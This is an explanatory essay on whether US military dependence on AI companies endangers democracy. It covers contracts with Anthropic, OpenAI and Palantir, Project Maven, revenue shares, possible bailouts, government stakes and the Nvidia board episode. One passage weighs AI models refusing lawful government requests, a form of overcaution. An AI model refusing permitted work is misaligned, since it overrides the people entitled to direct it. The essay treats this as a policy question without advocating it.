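# AI companies, defence dependence and the risk to democracy

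## What the argument says and where it comes from

Armed forces and government agencies, above all in the United States, now buy artificial intelligence from a small number of private companies that sell much the same products to the public. Some researchers and campaigners think this trade endangers democracy. They argue that if a state cannot defend itself without a company, the company can press it for money, favourable laws and freedom from scrutiny. Others fear the reverse, that governments will dominate the companies and use their products to escape legal and political limits. The debate intensified in 2025 and 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed contracts with leading AI developers and then fell out with one of them, Anthropic, over how the military could use its models.

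Chen, Park and Pasternack (2025), in *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech*, gave the argument its clearest short form. They published the essay in June 2025, about a month after the Trump administration asked Congress for a defence budget of $1 trillion, and most of it describes contracts and business partnerships. The causal claim comes in the last paragraph. American national security relies on private vendors, so the vendors who win large contracts gain "outsized geopolitical influence". As AI companies make themselves essential to defence they will be able to steer the security apparatus, "repurposing public power to meet their bottom lines", and this puts open societies and individual freedom at risk. Spelled out, that is a chain of five steps:

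1. The state relies on private companies for AI.
2. Few companies can supply it, and they are hard to replace.
3. This gives them bargaining power.
4. They turn that power into money, favourable policy or freedom from oversight.
5. Democracy and individual freedom suffer.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false, and the essay supports some better than others. It documents the Pentagon's reliance on contractors well. The Pentagon committed $415 billion to them in fiscal year 2022, roughly half its total budget authority. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle already supplied it with data storage and computing. Within six weeks of the November 2024 election, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon announced partnerships with defence-technology companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Chen and colleagues offer almost no evidence that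 the suppliers are hard to replace. They name eleven technology companies that do such work or want it, which if anything suggests that the Pentagon could replace them.

The essay asserts the bargaining power without evidence. It does show that there is money involved, but the $415 billion covers everything the Pentagon buys from contractors, and the essay gives no figure for the AI companies' share. It also claims, without giving an example, that companies entwined with national security can better shield themselves from oversight. It does describe how the harm to freedom could come about. A company improves its image recognition on civilian data, a military tests the resulting tools, and the company then sells them to police forces, with little transparency. That could well happen, but the essay names no police force that bought such a tool.

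A later report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, fills some of these gaps. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) examined procurement data and found that much of the spending on military AI went to a handful of firms. They also found that counting companies overstates the competition, because some depend on others. Saildrone and Shield AI, two makers of uncrewed craft, rely on Palantir for key components, and Anthropic's model reached the military through systems belonging to Palantir and Amazon. By their figures, the newcomers are still much smaller than Lockheed Martin, the largest defence contractor, which took in $76 billion from its contracts in fiscal year 2025, against $903 million for Palantir and $912 million for Anduril.

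Even with better procurement data, it will be hard to show the middle step of the argument, that military dependence gives AI companies political influence. An AI company that gets its way in Washington may owe its success to donations, lobbying or persuasion, none of which requires the military to depend on it. Toh and Ayoub put weight on persuasion. They say the companies present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as the only people able to build it. If officials believe that, the companies gain influence whether or not it is true. So a favourable law or a generous contract is weak evidence for the argument unless someone can also show that officials gave way because they could not do without the supplier.

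### Dependence, bargaining power and who would hold it

The argument relies on two concepts that are easy to confuse, dependence and bargaining power. A government *depends* on a supplier when it could not stop using that supplier without serious loss for a considerable time. Heavy spending does not prove dependence, since an army can spend a great deal on fuel and still change its supplier within weeks. *Bargaining power* is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more if no deal were made. A government can therefore depend on a supplier and still have more bargaining power, if the supplier would lose even more without a deal.

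Makers of heavy weapons are often in that weak position. Bernice Yeung explains in *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) that the Pentagon is a monopsony, or sole buyer, of missiles and aircraft carriers, and that it grew used to dictating how suppliers structured deals and scheduled production. Technology companies would not accept this. Lauren Dailey, who worked on purchasing in the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, said in a 2021 podcast that in that market the department was "not even an important minority buyer". A company with millions of civilian customers can refuse a contract that a missile maker would have to take. This is probably the best reason to think AI companies might bargain harder than the arms makers did, and it has little to do with the quality of their models.

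*Concentration of power* means that a small number of people who are hard to remove make a growing share of the decisions that bind others. Those people may work in companies, in government or in both, and writers who use the phrase often have different groups in mind.

Chen and colleagues mean the companies, as does the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes AI as fundamentally about concentrating power in large technology firms. But the institute also argues that AI companies were losing money on an expensive product and sought subsidies and steady public contracts, often military ones, to reduce their risk. If so, the companies needed the state too, and the state had some of the bargaining power.

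In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the danger comes from the presidency. He notes that presidents have never really controlled the federal bureaucracy, because nobody can supervise millions of employees. AI could change this by applying a president's preferences directly to decisions throughout the government. It would also remove the shortage of staff that now forces officials to choose which laws to enforce and against whom. He adds three further ways AI could strengthen the president: AI-enabled attacks could justify lasting emergency powers, government messaging could drown out everyone else, and military systems could escape inspection by Congress and the courts because the model is opaque and its use is secret. In this account the companies are little more than suppliers. Much of the argument is a forecast based on legal doctrine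 and on the courts' tendency to defer to presidents in emergencies, though Rozenshtein acknowledges exceptions to that tendency.

Another version of the argument is that the state and technology companies are fusing. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (May 2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that advanced technologies can no longer grow without state support, so technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state now have reason to capture it. He feared a "hybrid Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state, in which public institutions serve the aims of a narrow technology elite. His chief example was Elon Musk, who then held wide authority in the federal government while running his own companies. Bremmer also suggested, though he worded it as a guess, that government data might be feeding Musk's AI models. Davutoğlu,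 in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, describes a quieter merger. The United States has not nationalised its AI developers, but security agencies test their models and consult their executives, export controls on chips set a national boundary around their growth, and the companies gradually become part of what the state can do. She does not call this subordination, but she worries that it is happening through executive and classified channels before civilian rules exist.

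It matters which of these is right, because a remedy for one can make another worse. After OpenAI signed a defence contract in 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) "were a government project", according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. That idea may reassure someone who fears the companies, but it will not reassure someone persuaded by Rozenshtein.

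The accounts also predict different outcomes when a company and a government disagree. If companies hold the power, a company should be able to refuse a demand and remain a supplier. If the executive holds it, a company that refuses should suffer for it, and the work should continue on the government's terms. Under fusion, the two should rarely quarrel openly. The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest thing to a test, but it has not settled the matter. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, judge that the Pentagon won the immediate fight but remained dependent on the technology industry.

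### From wartime planning to five arms makers

The American government's relationship with its suppliers was once different. Toh and Mullins recount that during the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons. They allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages. Private firms did the manufacturing, but it would be hard to say that they controlled the government.

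President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, thought the Cold War had changed how the United States armed itself. In the speech reproduced in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said the country had no armaments industry until the Second World War, because makers of ploughshares could make swords when required. Now it had a permanent one, alongside a defence establishment that directly employed three and a half million people. Eisenhower considered this necessary, but he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex" and the "disastrous rise of misplaced power".

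Eisenhower's farewell address warned about the "conjunction" of a vast military and a large arms industry, though people usually quote it against arms companies. The danger he described is closer to the military and industry merging than to companies ruling the government. He also named two opposite dangers in research: that federal money might come to dominate scholars, and that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". President Joe Biden followed his example in January 2025, using his own farewell address to warn of a "tech industrial complex" and of an oligarchy taking shape in America (Michigan Public, 2025).

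By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing the development of military technology to contractors and shedding much of its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. The shift sped up over the next two decades. Officials expected commercial competition to make innovation faster and cheaper. Toh and Mullins think the shift largely failed to achieve this because the competition did not last.

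In the autumn of 1993, after the Cold War, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry invited about two dozen defence executives to a dinner, now known in the industry as "the Last Supper", and told them to plan for lasting cuts. Mergers followed. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the number of firms fell from more than 75 to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, which together receive about a third of the value of the Pentagon's yearly contracts. The Pentagon's own review, *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), reports a fall from 51 prime contractors (firms that deal with the government directly) to five, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022). Suppliers of tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, of fixed-wing aircraft from eight to three, and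 of satellites from eight to four.

This history shows that having few suppliers led to worse terms for the government, but it gives less support to the argument's conclusion about democracy. Toh and Ayoub give the example of TransDigm, a maker of spare parts, which avoided certifying its costs to the government on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profit. The large contractors also won political support by spreading their factories over many congressional districts. Anduril, with plants in Mississippi and Georgia, may be doing the same. Overcharging and protected budgets cost taxpayers money, but showing that they lead to a loss of democracy or liberty takes a further argument. Moreover, the number of suppliers fell after the government cut its orders and told them to expect further cuts.

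### Project Maven and the end of the bans

Silicon Valley's early growth depended on military money. Fairchild Semiconductor, one of its founding companies, won defence contracts for silicon semiconductors, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA paid for early work on computing and the internet. In the 1990s and 2000s the newer companies found consumers more profitable and mostly lost interest in the Pentagon. The Pentagon had more need of them, partly because the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which President Bill Clinton signed in the 1990s, requires it to look for commercial products before building its own. Palantir invoked the act in a 2016 lawsuit to win an Army contract. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter said at Stanford University that the two sides must "rebuild the bridge", and he opened an office near Google's headquarters to sign contracts in months instead of years.

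Project Maven, which began in 2017, was the first large result. Analysts had far more drone and satellite footage than they could watch, so the project was to build software that could pick out people and objects in it. Google was the main industrial partner. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, according to Castelino (2018) in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. Its central sentence was "Google should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018). Dozens of employees resigned. On 1 June the company told staff that it would not renew the 18-month contract when it expired in March 2019, though The Intercept (2018) reported that it had not promised to avoid other military AI work. A week later Google published principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance. In *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work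 on Artificial Intelligence*, Kelleher (2018) reported this as a concession to the months of protest.

Maven continued after Google left, which matters for the argument about dependence. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards, Microsoft and Amazon took on parts of the work, and the Pentagon later made Maven a permanent programme with its own line in the budget. The military could therefore replace its leading AI supplier in 2018, but Maven was still a pilot project then. Palantir has been the main industry partner ever since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Palantir also owns Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project and now helps commanders choose targets.

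The episode also shows that a technology company's own engineers may be the people with leverage over it, though they seem to have less now. In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed an open letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, but both companies still signed agreements for classified military work that spring. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compared the two protests and concluded that the employees' leverage appeared limited.

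By then the companies had dropped their written bans. They began to change their position before Donald Trump returned to office, although Chen and colleagues date the change to his return. Until 10 January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its AI, prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day OpenAI deleted the second phrase, a change The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). It kept a narrower rule against using the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI first said the change was for clarity, then added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, observed that the new text replaced safety with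 legality, since much warfare is lawful.

Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. That July, the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI to build prototypes of AI agents for military use. The timing is some evidence that one president's favour does not explain the shift. OpenAI had already shifted under Biden, whose Pentagon created a unit in 2024 to speed up the adoption of AI models, and the work would have been commercially attractive under either party.

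### How AI differs from earlier arms

An army owns the missiles it buys but mostly rents its AI, which Toh and Mullins argue leaves it with limited capacity to control or inspect the models it relies on. Developers keep changing their models after the sale. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that one update crippled AI systems at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and heightened the administration's fears over who controls the technology. A missile has one use, but the same language model may be used in recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence and targeting, so losing it would disrupt many kinds of work at once. Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, which a rifle maker could not do with a rifle. Toh and Ayoub quote the Pentagon's position that its models should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military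 applications".

Refusals are the hardest of these features to place in the argument. A model that refuses to help officials spy on citizens unlawfully protects individual freedom, but one that refuses an elected government's lawful request lets a private company overrule that government. The other features differ from older practice mainly in degree, since a sole maker of spare parts also has power over its customer long after the first sale. A military can avoid these other features by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, on its own machines, where no supplier can update it or switch it off remotely.

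## What defence contracts and government backing are worth to AI companies

The Pentagon's contracts with developers of general-purpose AI models have drawn more attention than their dollar value justifies. They are small compared with both the military's budget and the companies' other revenue. The government can help or harm these companies far more in other ways, such as by restricting what they sell or rescuing them if they fail.

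### Budgets, ceilings and money spent

The Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for the Pentagon in fiscal year 2027, an increase of 42 percent (Edwards, *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*, 2026). Nearly $55 billion would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body that works on drones and autonomous systems. Another $29.5 billion would pay for AI Arsenal, a programme of secure data centres, supercomputers and processors (Edwards, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, 2026). Little of this would reach the developers of AI models directly. Drone makers would presumably get most of the autonomous warfare money, and chipmakers and builders most of the AI Arsenal money. A Pentagon official described AI Arsenal as "government-owned AI infrastructure". It could make the military less reliant on private computing, though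 the Pentagon would still need somebody's models to run on it.

Congress has to approve these sums and may change them. By August, three of the four committees that handle the request had revised it, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $1.07 trillion for the main defence bill, which excludes military construction and nuclear weapons. The committee also complained that the previous year's request had relied on one-time money for its growth. Such funding does not guarantee suppliers orders the following year.

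Contract announcements tend to overstate what companies receive, because the headline figure is usually the most the government may spend under the agreement. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in *The Pentagon Is Eating Silicon Valley* (October 2026) that the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its public notice, or about 1 percent of the maximum. Even the full $800 million for all four companies would be less than 3 percent of the Pentagon's request for AI Arsenal.

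Companies that sell software platforms and computing have the larger contract ceilings. In the summer of 2025 the Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which merged 75 existing contracts into one. A few months earlier the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for Maven Smart System to about $1.3 billion through 2029. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have competed since December 2022 for orders under a cloud-computing contract with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. None of these figures shows what the government has paid. The Army agreement averages at most $1 billion a year, close to the $903 million that Toh and Ayoub counted for all of Palantir's contracts in fiscal year 2025. Much of the $10 billion may therefore be for work that Palantir already had or could expect.

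### How much of their revenue comes from government

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was roughly $14 billion, a figure that Particle News attributes to the company itself. The agreement was therefore worth at most

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7 percent

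of a year's revenue. By the time Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few months later, its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, and the same $100 million would have been about 0.2 percent. For Google, whose parent company took in $350 billion in 2024, it is about 0.03 percent.

Annualised figures can overstate a growing company's revenue, but Anthropic's public filing in October 2026 supports the same conclusion. The company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). It said that contracts with government agencies made up less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV Profit as *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The Pentagon had broken with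 Anthropic by then, which may partly explain the low share, but it does not explain the 0.7 percent figure, because that calculation assumes the Pentagon spent as much as it could.

Palantir depends far more on government sales than Anthropic does. According to its 2024 annual report, government customers, some of them abroad, accounted for 55 percent of its revenue. If the Pentagon stopped buying from both companies, Palantir would lose a large part of its revenue and Anthropic would lose very little. Judged by revenue alone, Anthropic should be able to bargain harder, even though Palantir's software is probably more deeply embedded in military work.

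Some other technology companies have moved towards Palantir's position. The journalist Sharon Weinberger, who wrote *Valley of Death*, argues that commercial technology firms and the arms industry have transformed each other. The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told her that five years earlier, every drone company he had backed was trying to sell delivery drones to Walmart, and that they now put the military first and get 90 percent of their revenue from it. These companies may lobby hard for defence spending, but they have as little bargaining power as the missile makers.

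The developers of general-purpose models have sometimes sold to the government for almost nothing. In 2025 Anthropic offered federal agencies a year's use of its AI model, Claude, for $1, and OpenAI and Google announced similar discounts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales, called the response "overwhelming". Such a low price does not suggest that the companies had much leverage over the government. They may have hoped to gain it later, since agencies that build their work around a product may eventually pay much more to keep it. They may also have wanted the reputation that comes with government use, or simply not wanted to lose the business to a competitor.

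### What the government can do to a company it barely pays

Sales to the government are a poor measure of its power over a company. The government supplied less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but the company warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could make it lose business far beyond its federal contracts, and it gave recent examples. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure that it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions.

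Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so a warning of this kind proves little by itself. But the June shutdown did happen. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

Civilian customers make it easier for an AI company to turn down a military contract, but they also give the government much more to threaten, because export controls can restrict commercial business that had nothing to do with the contract. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also depends on the government more directly. According to NDTV Profit, it told investors that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to its business.

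### Too important to fail

Government backing could also be worth a great deal to AI companies if it meant the state would not let them go bankrupt. Banks enjoyed a version of this in 2008, when the government judged several of them "too big to fail". The prospect of a rescue is valuable even if none comes, because lenders charge less when they think the state will cover a borrower's debts, and executives can take larger risks. The claim about defence is that a military that cannot do without an AI company has in effect guaranteed the company's survival.

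OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, came close to asking publicly for such a guarantee at a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2025, when she suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. That would have left taxpayers liable for some of the loans. She withdrew the word the same day. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, though he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

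Sacks disputes the second step of the argument, that the companies are hard to replace. If he was right, no single developer is too important to fail. Bankruptcy also would not necessarily interrupt service to the military, because a bankrupt company can keep operating while its shareholders lose their money, and a buyer can take over its models and staff. But Sacks's reasoning depends on only one company failing at a time.

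The companies' finances make that assumption doubtful. In *circular finance*, suppliers put money into a customer, which then spends it on the suppliers' products. Anthropic raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google in convertible debt, a loan that later turns into shares. It has also promised to buy $110 billion of computing from Amazon and $111 billion from Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft prospectus. Anthropic has committed a further $86 billion to renting Nvidia's processors through smaller cloud companies, and more than $160 billion to leasing Google's chips through arrangements with Broadcom. It cannot cancel about $450 billion of its cloud agreements. Muppidi and Hirsch report a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for all of its computing and infrastructure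 contracts.

If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon and Google could lose money on their investments in it and on the computing they expected to sell. Both also supply the Pentagon's cloud, so although the military could easily replace Anthropic, the company's failure might hurt suppliers that would take longer to replace. The danger is not immediate, because Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June and can drop some contracts at short notice, including one with SpaceX. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is also less alarming than it looks, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that resulted largely from the company's own rising value.

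A general collapse would give the government a reason to intervene that has little to do with defence. The AI industry makes up about 3.6 percent of the American economy and will receive almost $1 trillion of investment in 2026, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Officials might rescue it to protect pensions and jobs even if the armed forces had never bought a model. National security would make the rescue easier to justify but may not be the deciding factor.

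Opposition to a bailout has formed early. On 29 October 2026 Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar, with 11 other Democrats, introduced a House resolution against one. The resolution, quoted in part in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, calls on Congress to refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies that face collapse through their exposure to AI. It asks the government to help workers and others harmed by a crash, and criticises regulators for failing to scrutinise circular financing. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate. Some conservatives agree. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urged Republicans to adopt the same position, arguing that companies should bear the cost of their own failures. In an earlier report, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*,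 Matthew Sherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urged policymakers to prepare for the companies' demands.

The House resolution is not binding, and Congress has changed its mind about bailouts before. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, but it passed a revised version four days later, after share prices had plunged. Still, a company counting on a rescue would have to deal with opponents in both parties, and with the Democrats who won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections.

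As of early December 2026 the government has not openly rescued a frontier AI company, even after the Nasdaq stock index had its worst week since 2020. None has yet faced bankruptcy, so it is unclear what officials would do if one did. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that a rescue is already under way in a less visible form. They use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, which help distressed businesses through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their main example of a covert bailout is a bill, passed by the Senate in November, that would make it easier to build data centres. They also cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to relax its requirements for some data-centre debt, and a White House request that agencies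 limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

These measures could be worth more to the industry than all of its defence contracts. It is less clear whether they amount to a bailout, because the definition would cover almost any policy an industry likes unless it is limited to policies that officials adopt to save companies in trouble. The timing offers some support for calling them a bailout, since the request about liability came on 12 November, in a month when investors were abandoning AI shares. But the administration was already promoting data centres and lighter regulation in July 2025, during the boom. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also do not trace the measures to the military's need for the companies. Lobbying and a belief in economic growth would explain them just as well.

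### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has also begun to buy stakes in private companies. By October 2026 it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to acquire them, costing about $30 billion in total, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Most of the companies make chips, mine or process minerals, or build quantum computers, and none is a frontier AI company.

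The largest of the chip investments, in Intel, is perhaps the nearest thing so far to a national-security rescue, but its terms were not generous. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about 10 percent of the company. The government put in $8.9 billion, but $5.7 billion of that was grants it had already awarded but not yet paid, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. Intel therefore gave up about a tenth of its shares largely for money it already had reason to expect. By October 2026 the government's holding was worth about $41 billion.

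OpenAI has offered the US government shares that the government had not publicly requested. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion (Avcioglu, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, 2026). Under the proposal, the government would also hold equal stakes in the other leading developers through a common fund. Altman had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. He argued that it was the best way to share the gains from AI with the public.

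OpenAI had made a related proposal in April for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. The fund was one of several ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper that OpenAI introduced as "intentionally early and exploratory". The paper acknowledged a risk that the gains would "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", The Decoder reported. The magazine Noema welcomed the fund as a way to spread ownership when wealth goes increasingly to those who "own the robots". Altman's offer of shares may be sincere, but it could also help OpenAI, which was trying to ease political pressure in Washington at the time.

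Trump answered "I might" when *TIME* asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July.

Townhall argues that government shareholdings lead companies to expect a rescue, because a government that owns part of a business will hesitate to let it fail. This seems less plausible if OpenAI gave the government its shares for free, because the Treasury would have no money invested to lose. A fund that paid dividends to every citizen might create more pressure for a rescue, since millions of voters would lose income if the companies collapsed.

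Others worry more about how the shares would affect the government. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, but "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". It could favour the companies it partly owns over their competitors. He adds that the administration acquired these stakes without Congress's approval, unlike the bank investments of 2008.

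A small stake would give the government little formal control. It has no seat on Intel's board, and at Anthropic the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes after the listing, so they could outvote an owner of 5 percent. U.S. Steel is an exception, because the government holds a "golden share" that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. The more serious problem is that a government with shares in an AI company would also be its regulator and its customer. The government is already in a similar position with Nvidia, which makes the most widely used AI processors. Under a rule of January 2026, it collects a share of the proceeds when it licenses certain AI chips for sale to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). It therefore earns money from sales that its officials are supposed to block when national security is at risk. Trump has said it is "probably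 not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia as well. He owns shares in the company himself, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel added provisions to the draft 2027 defence bill that would limit the Pentagon's direct investments in companies, create a board to oversee them and require briefings. Progressives are already considering how to use the government's shares in companies for their own goals, with the 2028 presidential election in mind, according to Mueller (2026) in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*. The next administration would inherit any influence the shares carry, whatever it wanted from the companies.

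### The Nvidia board

In November 2026 Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors of Nvidia, an AI company in which the government owned no shares, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had resigned on 12 November in a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. After the pressure from Trump and Vance, it reinstated him on 23 November.

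The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed applying stronger pressure through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct manufacturing towards military needs. The act does not explicitly allow the government to choose a company's chief executive. But Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* says officials could have threatened to make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects, at a cost to its profits. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. It is unclear whether the idea reached Trump, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see it as a threat. The evidence for the president's own lobbying is much firmer, since Trump described it himself on television.

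National security was only one of the reasons. Trump and Vance had also come to see Huang as uniquely able to steady the financial markets, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which summarises the Post's report. Nvidia had become too important for the administration to leave alone. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board suggested that Trump had assured the directors that his administration would not punish Nvidia over possible violations of export-control or securities law if they rehired Huang. If so, the company's importance gave it some freedom from oversight, which is the fourth step of the argument. But the directors had decided against Huang and then gave way to the president. The episode therefore looks more like the fusion that Bremmer described, with the chief executive and the president on one side and the board on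 the other, than like a company dictating to the state.

HeadTopics' *Pentagon Denies Plan to Use Korean War Law* reports that Pete Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thought the reported discussions reflected an administration less interested in setting rules than in commanding particular companies. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the act at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that export controls would have been more effective than the act. Congress may clarify the terms on which Huang returned. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled his testimony for December, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the committee from January, said that Nvidia's executives and board "still owe Congress answers".

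## How armed forces come to depend on a supplier

In 2026, within about eight months, the Pentagon stopped using an Anthropic AI model that had become part of its classified work. In the same year it made Palantir's software a permanent part of how American commanders find and strike targets. The two companies had supplied parts of the same system. Their experiences are the best available evidence on the second step of the argument, that AI suppliers are hard to replace.

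A supplier can be hard to replace because nobody else makes anything as good, or because of *lock-in*, which is when the money, time, retraining and lost data involved in switching keep a buyer from leaving. Lock-in can continue after the product stops being the best, so a buyer may keep paying for something it would no longer choose.

### What Maven does and why Palantir owns it

The Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite images, radar and written intelligence onto one map. Computer-vision software marks possible targets. A user picks one, compares the weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. An earlier assessment of Army exercises found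 that about 20 people using Maven could match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Weapons and sensors also improved over those years, so neither comparison isolates the software's effect. But if the comparisons are even roughly right, an army that lost Maven would need far more trained staff or would strike far fewer targets.

American taxpayers paid to develop Maven, but Palantir owns it because of a September 2020 contract. Palantir won that contract, worth up to $91.2 million, in open competition and used it to adapt its existing commercial platform to military targeting through repeated tests and demonstrations. The contract gave the government no rights to the code Palantir wrote, according to Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023), a partly redacted explanation of why officials did not seek other bids for the next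 purchase. The government kept its own data and some rights to models and code that it had supplied and Palantir had modified. Owning the new code might not have ended the military's dependence on Palantir, because Maven runs on the company's existing platform, which would still have required a licence.

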